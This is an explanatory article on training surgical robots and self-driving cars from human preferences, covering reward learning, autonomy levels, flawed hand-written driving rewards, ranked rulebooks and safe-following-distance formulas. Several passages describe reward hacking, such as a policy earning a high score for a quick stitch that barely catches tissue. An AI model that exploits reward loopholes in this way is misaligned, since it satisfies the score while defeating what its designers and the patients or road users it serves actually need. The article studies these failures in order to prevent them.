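# Learning human-preferred actions for surgical robots and self-driving cars

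## What it means for a robot to learn preferred actions

Preference learning methods train a robot on people's judgments about how it should act. Engineers use them when they cannot write down the right action for every case. For example, a surgical robot joining two ends of bowel has to decide where to place the next stitch. The thread may cut through the tissue if the stitch is too close to the edge, and the join may leak if the stitch is too far from the last one. The tissue also stretches and shifts as the needle pulls on it. Similarly, a self-driving car turning at a junction across the path of an oncoming car has to decide whether to go now, which may make the other driver brake, or wait, which holds up everyone behind. Surgeons and experienced drivers make these decisions in a second or two, and most of them could not write out the rule they used.

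KAIST's *Age of Robots Making Human-Like Judgments* (2026), a press release from a South Korean research university, uses the same two tasks, suturing and navigating a complex intersection, as examples of a machine having to pick the most suitable of many possible actions. The university's researchers argue that to do this, the machine needs a score for actions that reflects human judgment. Building such a score has usually taken thousands to tens of thousands of human evaluations, and much of the research in this field aims to reduce that number.

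### Basic terms

A *policy* is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A car's policy takes input from cameras and other sensors and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration many times a second. A *trajectory* is a planned or executed path over time, such as a needle's curve through tissue or a car's position and speed through a junction. Researchers often cut trajectories into short segments so that people can judge them quickly.

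A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, used as an example to copy, such as a surgeon's hand movements at the robot's console or a log of a driver's steering and braking. A *comparison* is a person's judgment that one of two trajectories is better than the other, which only requires watching them. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores behaviour. A training algorithm adjusts the function until the trajectories people preferred get the higher scores.

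### Copying people, or learning what they value

The most direct way to use human skill is to copy it, which researchers call imitation learning. In its simplest version, an algorithm takes recorded pairs of a situation *s* and a human action *a*, and makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by adjusting the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all the pairs. This sum doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones, so if the drivers in the recordings cut in front of oncoming cars, the policy will too. The car can also drift, because a small error puts it slightly off any line that a human drove, where the recordings offer less guidance and the next error tends to be bigger.

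In reward learning, engineers first fit a reward model *R* to human judgments, then search for the policy whose trajectories τ earn the highest expected score *R*(τ). The usual search method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives scores, and makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Reward learning can produce behaviour better than any demonstration, because people can often recognise a good stitch that they could not sew themselves.

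However, the search will also exploit flaws in the reward. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review of 220 studies, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) call this the persistent vulnerability of the approach, in which the machine finds a shortcut that satisfies the mathematical reward but violates the clinical intent. For example, a reward model might learn from the clips people liked that good suturing looks smooth and quick. It might then give a high score to a smooth, quick stitch in which the needle barely catches the tissue.

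The two routes also require different work from people. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a summary of work from a University of Southern California laboratory, Bıyık writes that adapting a general-purpose robot model usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, mostly recorded by an expert operating the robot remotely. Choosing the better of two clips is often much easier, but the choice carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration shows what to do at every moment of the task. A robot that learns from comparisons alone may therefore need even more interactions than one that learns from demonstrations, and Bıyık considers that burden impractical for ordinary users too.

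A single answer does its work by shifting belief between possible reward functions. If ω stands for the unknown parameters of the reward, *D* for the collected answers, and *q* for a person's answer to a question *S*, then

P(ω | *D*) ∝ P(ω) × the product of P(*q* | ω, *S*) over all answers in *D*.

The first factor is the belief before any answers. The others are the probabilities that a person with values ω would have given each answer. Researchers often calculate these with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. In an invented example, there are only two candidates for what people want at the junction, a "courteous" reward that mostly penalises making others brake and a "brisk" one that mostly penalises waiting. Both start at 50%. Someone prefers the clip in which the car waits. If that answer has a probability of 0.8 under the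 courteous reward and 0.3 under the brisk one, belief in the courteous reward rises to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 73%. A second answer with the same probabilities raises it to about 88%. Belief in either reward never reaches certainty, which is sensible because people misjudge clips and change their minds.

In practice engineers mix the methods. Bıyık describes using expert demonstrations to form the starting belief and comparisons to refine it.

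These calculations do not measure safety. A comparison records which of two trajectories someone preferred, and both may be dangerous. A viewer may prefer the neater of two needle paths even though both run too close to an artery the viewer cannot see. A passenger may prefer the quicker turn across traffic because it happened to end without a collision. Showing that an action is safe therefore requires evidence beyond people's preferences.

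### Why a moving machine differs from a chatbot

Preference comparisons are also a standard tool for training chatbots, and much of the mathematics carries over to robots, but the consequences of mistakes differ. A chatbot in training can produce thousands of bad answers that a computer scores and throws away, and users can often ignore a bad answer, whereas a cut in an artery or a collision can't be undone.

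Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which is dangerous on a real surgical robot or car. A car cannot safely learn which gaps are too small by driving into them. Researchers therefore let the policy explore in simulation, then have to determine how well what it learned carries over to the real machine. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies in surgery that measured the same task both in simulation and on a real robot. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

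People also have little time to correct a machine's mistake. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a person might need to notice a mistake and react. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, describes the same problem in medicine, where a device may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Agler adds that clinicians may defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and that people who handle a device less lose track of what it and the patient are doing. Human supervision therefore protects less than it seems to, and may protect even less as machines improve. However, Agler also expects autonomous functions to perform some tasks more consistently than people do, and to spare users the fatigue that leads to errors in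 long procedures.

The machine also works from partial information. A parked van can hide a cyclist from a car's sensors, and fat can hide a blood vessel from a surgical camera. Agler warns that autonomous systems may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or unexpected changes in the patient's condition. Past human judgments are likely to offer the least guidance in these cases.

The people a robot could hurt don't always get to judge its actions. Surgeons judge a surgical robot's stitches because the patient is under anaesthetic. Passengers or paid reviewers judge a self-driving car, and cyclists who share the road with it aren't asked. Chatbots can also harm people who don't use them, but a car in traffic puts strangers at risk on every trip.

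### Where surgery stands

Surgical robots vary widely in how much they do on their own. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* traces the common scale of autonomy, which runs from level 0 to level 5, to a proposal by Yang and colleagues. The engineering society SAE International has a scale for driving with the same numbers. The matching numbers can mislead, since level 3 means different things in the two fields.

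| Level | Surgery | Surgical robots cleared by the FDA, 2015–2023 | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual tools, no robot | Not counted | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
| 1 | The robot assists; the surgeon controls it throughout | 42 (86%) | The car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The robot carries out a specific task on instruction | 4 (8%) | The car handles steering and speed; the driver watches the road at all times |
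| 3 | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient and acts on it under the surgeon's oversight | 3 (6%) | The car drives in stated conditions; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | The robot plans and performs sequences with little human input | 0 | The car drives in stated conditions and needs no person as a fallback |
| 5 | The robot performs whole procedures alone | 0 | The car drives wherever a person could |

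*Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes the two lowest robotic levels in dental implant surgery. A level 1 robot steadies and guides the handpiece while the clinician holds it. A level 2 robot drills the bone itself, following the plan, while the clinician supervises.

The counts in the table come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, in which Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and identified 49 distinct robots. Of the three robots at level 3, TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants, iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 takes prostate biopsies, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. AquaBeam, one of the four at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a planned path. At both levels, the surgeon reviews the plan or action and decides whether the robot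 should carry it out.

Autonomy on this scale has little to do with learning. Most of the autonomous functions that Lee and colleagues found rely on conventional feedback control, and makers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots. In those two, it helped with tasks such as moving the camera and lining up the robot's map with the patient's body. Neither was a level 3 robot, although the maker of ARTAS advertises machine learning on its website. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data. Most of the 49 reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show, mainly through non-clinical tests, that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one.

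Experts disagree about the labels. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* lists level 4 as absent from clinical use, whereas *Surgery 4.0* puts both laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at that level because the machine cuts in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved it. Lee and colleagues, who also consider how much the robot decides, put bone milling at level 3. A level number therefore roughly describes the division of labour, but it is a poor measure of risk, which depends on the procedure.

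The FDA had authorised more robotic systems by late 2026, but the newer ones are not obviously different in kind. The total is now more than 50, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. That total is not split by level, and Shahid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still use the 2015–2023 count for their own split. Agler cites one newer clearance, for Moon Surgical's Maestro, which covers software that recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. Robots have done more in research laboratories. *The robotic PIANO* notes that experimental systems have joined pieces of intestine under supervision in controlled conditions, and a robot from Johns Hopkins University has carried out steps of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. But Shahid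 and colleagues found no report in the literature up to March 2026 of a policy trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously inside a living patient.

In September 2026 the FDA released a 50-page draft on what makers of robotically assisted devices should submit before sale. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported that it covers topics from latency and instrument control to clinical data and training. The draft leaves out autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, as the insurer Medmarc pointed out in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. A public workshop on December 2 and 3 covered those robots. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) described the workshop as a way to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to weigh benefits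 against risks. The United States therefore does not yet have detailed guidance for surgical robots that act on learned judgment.

### Where driving stands

In driving, the most important distinction is between driver assistance and driverless service. With driver assistance, at levels 1 and 2, the car may steer, brake and change lanes, but a licensed person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. In a driverless service, at level 4, nobody is ready to take the wheel, and the passengers may be asleep. The car has to handle its own failures, for instance by pulling over, but the operator restricts it to an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and task in which the system is meant to work.

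Carmakers sell driver assistance in private cars in most large markets, but operators introduce driverless service one city at a time. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Alphabet's Waymo had reached 14 US cities by early September 2026, as Denver, San Diego and Tampa began to open. By mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was expanding across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Other companies run driverless taxis outside the United States, including Baidu, which opened a service in Wuhan, China, in 2022. This growth shows that customers and city authorities accept the cars, but crash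 records are needed to show that they are safe.

### The steps of the work

Building a machine that acts on human judgment follows roughly the same order in both fields. Engineers first decide what to write as fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light, and what to leave to learning. They choose whose judgment to collect, and whether to ask for demonstrations, comparisons or something else. They fit a reward model to the responses, sometimes using an algorithm to infer more labels from a small number of human ones. They then train a policy to score well on that reward, often starting from one that imitates people. They enforce safety limits separately from the learned reward, so that a high score cannot override them. They test the policy on recorded data, in simulation, and then on a closed track or on tissue outside the body, before using it on public roads or patients. After release,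 they monitor the policy and use the moments when a person took control or made a small correction in the next round of training.

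## Deciding which rules to write and which judgments to learn

If a truck stops suddenly ahead and the shoulder is clear, a good driver may steer two wheels onto the gravel to avoid a crash. The rule "never leave the road" would forbid this. Adding "unless necessary" would allow it, but an engineer would still have to tell the car what counts as necessary. Researchers face the same difficulty when they score driving software. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of rare driving scenes, that one common score heavily penalises going off-road, although a car in an emergency might reasonably do so.

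### Why written rules run out

Many rules depend on terms that no number defines, such as the "reasonable care" drivers owe other people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that the meaning of this duty follows social norms, changes over time, and becomes clearer only as courts rule on past accidents.

The newest international rules for self-driving cars keep this kind of wording, requiring a car to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The January draft called for a "competent and careful" driver and no "unreasonable safety risk", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation sets no single numerical threshold, so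 manufacturers have to argue from evidence that their car meets the standard. Engineers therefore have to interpret the standard and work out the rule themselves.

Rules also conflict and have many exceptions. For example, the rule against crossing a solid line can forbid a swerve that would avoid a crash. A full list of local driving rules would have to include cases as rare as not scaring farm animals, an example from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019). People's preferences differ too. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee near its user. How close is too close depends on the person and the situation, so listing everything that matters to people may be impossible.

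Surgical rules are also hard to write because they depend on anatomy that may be hidden. Engineers might give a robot a no-cut zone around an artery near the gallbladder, but inflammation can swell the tissue and hide the artery, so the robot can't locate the zone. A wide zone may make the operation impossible, and a narrow one may miss the artery. A rule against cutting any artery would be wrong, because removing a gallbladder requires clipping and cutting the small artery that supplies it while sparing the larger one that supplies the liver. The robot therefore has to tell the two arteries apart even when tissue hides them.

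### How hand-written rewards fail

Engineers who train a policy by reinforcement learning often combine their requirements into a weighted sum. At each step, a self-driving car gains points for progress and loses points for events such as collisions and sharp steering. The engineers choose how many points each is worth.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined whether such rewards describe good driving, regardless of which algorithm learns from them. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in depth, writing to the researchers to fill gaps in the descriptions. They then developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing any of checks 5 to 8 is a warning.

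| Check | The fault it looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of for good outcomes | 13 of the 19 papers clearly did this, and none of the eight studied in depth gave a safety guarantee for it |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
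| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 rewards did |
| 4. Loopholes | The policy can earn points by behaving badly | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car stuck to the track's centre when a better line existed |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | No count; a reward that omits passenger comfort is their example |
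| 6. Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repair costs are their example |
| 7. Trial and error | Engineers adjust the reward until the policy looks good | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers did |

A car that earns points only on arrival learns slowly, so engineers use shaping, which adds points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. However, these habits are sometimes wrong. In one paper, the car lost points for every lane change, which would discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

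The second check compares crashing halfway through a trip with staying parked. One reward that fails it comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. That reward gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimate that driving 500 metres and then crashing earns about 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

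The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the probability that the trip succeeds. Driving and parking score equally when

*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash).

One of the two rewards that passed the second check trained a car to cross junctions. It subtracted 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds, subtracted 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, or 20 steps. A successful crossing then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting out the 20-second time limit costs 100 steps, or −1. Solving for *p* gives

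*p* = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.

The reward would therefore favour driving even if the car crashed on nearly one crossing in six. The car would complete *p* / (1 − *p*) crossings on average, then crash halfway through the next, which gives about 5.6 crossings per collision. At 20 metres per crossing, it would crash once every 0.11 kilometres. The assumptions matter little here, since doubling the crossing time to eight seconds raises that distance only to about 0.125 kilometres.

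For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the most cautious of the nine rewards, which implies that the teenager crashes very roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. The junction reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to rule out policies that crash more often than the teenager.

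Small crash penalties have a practical use because a car that is still learning crashes often, and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. They left testing these approaches to later work. In most of the ten papers, the cars also learned in simulators or a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody, and Knox and colleagues exempt the racing game from real-world safety standards. The rewards are still a poor guide to what people want from a car.

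A weighted sum also handles the swerve off the road badly, because it can make the choice depend on how much driving time is left, a basis no driver would use. Another of the ten rewards subtracted 100 points once for hitting a pedestrian or vehicle, and 100 points for every tenth of a second on the sidewalk. A one-second swerve onto an empty sidewalk therefore loses ten times as many points as the crash it avoids. But the crash also ends the trip, so the car stops earning points for speed, which come to 600 a second at 60 kilometres an hour. When the points are added up, the swerve scores higher if more than about 1.5 seconds of driving remain, and the crash scores higher if fewer remain.

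Even with better weights, some outcomes are hard to express as points. Scoring progress by the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A common unit removes the arbitrary weights, but people still have to decide how much it costs to frighten a passenger or delay a cyclist.

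*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that studies still typically combine several goals into one weighted sum, which hides the trade-offs between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism, including of rewards written by language models, and proposes giving the learning algorithm goals ranked by priority instead.

### Ranking the rules

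Censi and colleagues developed such an ordering, called a rulebook, for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly the outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. Engineers then rank the rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

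Suppose the rule against collisions ranks above the rule to stay on the road. Braking in lane would hit the stopped truck at 8 metres a second, and swerving would put the car one metre onto the shoulder without a collision. Braking violates the collision rule by 8 and the road rule by 0, while swerving violates them by 0 and 1. The car should swerve, because that violates the higher rule less. If there were a cyclist on the shoulder, a still higher rule against harming people would reverse the choice. Unlike in a weighted sum, no distance driven on the shoulder can outweigh a collision.

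If a rule scores violations by degree, a car that has to break it can choose the smallest violation. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores a lane violation by how far the car strays, so a car that has to cross the line crosses it as little as possible. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the energy transferred to the body. A car that cannot avoid the person would then still slow down as much as it can.

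People still have to choose the order of the rules in a rulebook. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 metres a second suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would crash at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, which meant a faster crash but avoided blame. Some people would defend that choice and others would find it appalling, and mathematics can't determine who is right. Censi and colleagues argue that public debate and regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability, so that engineers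 don't have to.

Strict ranking can also rule out reasonable trade-offs. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, even a tiny reduction in that probability would outweigh every benefit of driving, so the car would stay parked. Engineers can avoid this by giving several rules equal rank and weighing them against each other. They then have to choose weights, which is difficult, but only for rules that share a rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that an ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

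Temporal logic offers a more exact way to write individual rules. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, with precise meanings. The rule for the shoulder might be

always (off the road → a crash was otherwise unavoidable).

A computer can check any recorded or planned trajectory against this formula, and can sometimes prove that a controller will never break it. However, the formula doesn't define "unavoidable", which depends on assumptions about braking and what other drivers will do. Basic temporal logic also labels a trajectory only as compliant or not, so it can't identify the least bad option when every available trajectory breaks some rule. Rulebooks can include such formulas as rules and add the ordering needed to compare those trajectories.

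### Restricting where the machine works

Engineers can also reduce the number of rules they need by limiting the operational design domain. A taxi that stays on mapped city streets in good weather doesn't need rules for snowdrifts or cattle. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's rulebooks for a limited area had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in around a dozen priority groups.

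The restriction removes whole classes of exceptions, but not the ones that arise inside the permitted area. A truck can stop suddenly on a mapped street in sunshine. Conditions can also change after the machine has started. A surgical team could limit a robot to patients whose scans show the arteries clearly, then open the abdomen and find inflammation that the scan missed. The machine therefore has to recognise that it has left its domain, and someone has to be ready to take over. A driverless taxi can often pull over and wait, but a robot that has begun to free a gallbladder cannot leave the operation unfinished.

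### Turning reasonable care into a formula

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving technology company, tried to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The last rule covers the stopped truck. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a car may break rules about lane lines or shoulders to avoid a crash if it causes no other collision.

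The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. Take a rear car travelling at speed *v*ᵣ and a front car at speed *v*_f, and assume the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at *B*. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond and accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b* until it stops. The minimum safe distance is

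*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car's acceleration is 3 m/s², its minimum braking is 4 m/s², and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.375 metres before braking, by which time it has reached 16.5 metres a second. It then needs 16.5² / 8 = 34.03 metres to stop. The front car needs 15² / 16 = 14.06 metres. The safe distance is therefore

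7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 ≈ 27.8 metres.

If engineers instead assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, its braking distance falls to 22.69 metres and the safe distance to 16.5 metres. Changing this one assumption shortens the safe distance by about 40%, even though the formula is equally exact in both cases.

Choosing *b* means deciding how much delay to accept for protection against poor braking. If a car keeps the 16.5-metre gap but manages only 4 m/s² on a wet surface, then in the formula's worst case it hits the stopped front car at about 9.5 metres a second, or 34 kilometres an hour. The longer gap reduces the number of cars that can use the lane each hour. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 27.8-metre gaps and about 2,500 with 16.5-metre gaps.

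The same is true of *B*, the hardest braking expected of the front car. Assuming the front car could stop instantly would raise the first result from 27.8 to 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that very cautious values would keep traffic from flowing normally, and argue that regulators should set the parameters.

Engineers can estimate such values from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) did so using a method from the engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts other vehicles' movements, infers acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories because those limits vary with weather, road and driving style. But someone still has to decide how much of the recorded behaviour the car must be ready for. If *B* is set at a level that 95% of recorded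 braking events stay below, one event in 20 is harder than the formula allows for.

If its assumptions hold, the model can guarantee safety, which a learned reward cannot. When the gap becomes too short, the car must brake, and the formula ensures that it has enough room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that a car that always brakes as required will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the safety of motion along the lane with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof.

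However, the model aims to ensure only that the car never causes an accident. It can't prevent every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can't avoid a driver who swerves into it. The proof also assumes that the car measures distances and speeds correctly. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains, engineers write each rule for a particular driving scenario, so a situation that nobody anticipated may have no rule.

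A no-cut zone has the same structure. In an invented example, a robot estimates an artery's position, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The chance that the artery lies more than 5 millimetres closer to the blade than estimated is then about 0.6%. If inflammation doubles the standard deviation to 4 millimetres, the chance rises to about 11%. A fixed 5-millimetre margin would therefore protect a patient with inflammation far less than one without it.

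### Sorting requirements

Censi and colleagues' design combines written rules with learning. Engineers write the rules that protect people and rank them highest. The car can learn lower-ranked details from data, such as how much space local drivers leave when they pass a parked car. Censi and colleagues argue that this lets the car adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the data. The argument holds only if the top rules cover the danger in question and the car can measure what those rules refer to.

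A requirement is a candidate for a fixed safety limit if people would not accept breaking it for any gain in speed, comfort or neatness. The machine must also be able to measure the limited quantity in time to act, and must always have some action that respects the limit. "Brake when the gap falls below the calculated distance" meets these conditions, but "never be in a collision" does not, because another car can hit a stationary one.

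A requirement belongs in a ranked rule if people would accept breaching it to prevent something worse and can say what that worse outcome is. Learning suits the remaining choices, where every option is acceptable and people can recognise the better one but cannot write down why.

| Requirement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the gap becomes too short | Fixed limit | The car can measure the gap and apply the brakes |
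| Stay on the road | Ranked rule, below avoiding a crash | People accept a breach for a reason they can state |
| Choose among several safe gaps at a junction | Learned preference | People differ on how briskly a car should go |
| Keep the blade away from an artery that is clearly visible and must be spared | Fixed limit | The robot can locate the artery and stop |
| Avoid pinching healthy tissue | Ranked rule, below stopping serious bleeding | The surgeon may need to clamp quickly |
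| Space stitches within a range that surgeons have approved | Learned preference | Surgeons can judge the better result by looking |

Some methods combine a written reward with human judgments. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) derives the terms of a reward from people's stated objectives and uses their preferences to narrow down the weights. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward, trains a policy on it, and corrects the reward using people's comparisons. The goal is to use fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch would require. But a learned reward can fail the same checks as a written one. Knox and colleagues warn against trusting it blindly, because engineers have no true reward to compare it with. Engineers can still test whether it scores a crash above staying parked, as some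 written rewards do.

The artery hidden by inflammation doesn't fit any row of the table. People would not accept an injury to it in exchange for a quicker operation, so it calls for a fixed limit, but the robot can't tell where that limit is. Learning from surgeons' preferences would not help, because the artery is hidden from them too. The robot should stop and hand over to the surgeon, who can feel the tissue, order another scan or change the operation.

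## Choosing whose judgment to collect and in what form

Once engineers decide that a robot should learn a choice, such as how far apart to space its stitches, they need judgments from people. A surgeon could sew the join herself, compare two clips of the robot sewing it, score one clip out of ten, nudge the robot's arm, take the controls, or say "smaller bites near the edge". Each type of response gives an algorithm different information and is prone to different errors.

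### Six forms of feedback

| Form | What the algorithm learns | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An action for every moment of the task | An expert who can operate the machine | The recording includes the expert's slips and habits |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two trajectories is better, but not why or by how much | Watching two clips | The answer is close to a coin flip when the clips look alike |
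| Numerical rating | How good one trajectory is on the rater's own scale | Watching one clip, plus training on the scale | One rater's 5 is another's 7 |
| Correction | Which part of the movement was wrong, and a better version of it | A person beside the machine who can adjust it safely | The person overshoots, or changes something by accident |
| Takeover | That a supervisor no longer wanted the machine to continue | Constant attention | The supervisor acts late, or out of nerves |
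| Speech | A goal or a reason, in general terms | A few seconds of talking | The words are vague, or the machine mishears them |

A comparison usually carries less than its maximum of one bit, because people make mistakes. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a person picks the trajectory they really prefer with probability *c*, the answer carries

1 + *c* log₂ *c* + (1 − *c*) log₂(1 − *c*) bits.

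At *c* = 0.8 this is only 0.28 bits, and at *c* = 0.5 it is zero.

Ranking many trajectories at once provides less information than the number of resulting pairs suggests. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* that a ranking of *m* trajectories yields (*m*² − *m*)/2 pairs, so 30 trajectories yield 435. But 30 trajectories can be ordered in only 30! ways, so the ranking carries at most about 108 bits. Most of the 435 pairs follow from the others, and an engineer who counts them as separate answers will overestimate how much information people have given.

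Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons, but they also contain mistakes. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that people often demonstrate tasks badly because robots with many joints are hard to operate remotely and because human attention and judgment are limited. A surgeon whose hand slips at the console records a bad example, but when she compares two clips, she can reject the one that shows the slip.

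Corrections are most useful for details. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey use demonstrations for the outline of a task, corrections to adjust one part of a movement, and preferences to rank repeated attempts. Their algorithm assumes that the person's version is better than nearby alternatives, which is false if someone bumps the arm. The older methods they describe multiply the probabilities of all three kinds of feedback, as if each were independent evidence. But one mistake can affect all three, as when a surgeon misjudges depth on a poor camera image and then demonstrates, corrects toward and prefers the same wrong needle path.

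A takeover shows that something worried the supervisor, but the error may have begun several seconds earlier. When there is no takeover, the supervisor may have approved of the driving or may have been looking elsewhere. Algorithms that learn from takeovers therefore have to make assumptions about when the error began and whether the absence of a takeover means approval.

People can give a reason when they speak, which the other forms don't allow. *From Words to Wheels* (2024) describes a system that turns commands, such as a carsick passenger's request for a smooth ride, into driving styles. Ten licensed drivers judged 1,000 driving events, and in 72% they thought the system matched the command better than a standard car-following model did. But driving that matches a command well may still be bad driving. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a car that received aggressive instructions drove faster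 and left shorter gaps, as the evaluators expected. Such driving reduces the safety margin for the people in the car ahead as well as for the passenger who asked for it.

### Driving and being driven

It seems natural to learn a car's style from its owner's driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do, using 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove through 14 traffic tasks. In a later session they rode as passengers through six of these tasks, grouped into four tests, while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. They weren't told that one style was their own, and the researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to make it harder to recognise.

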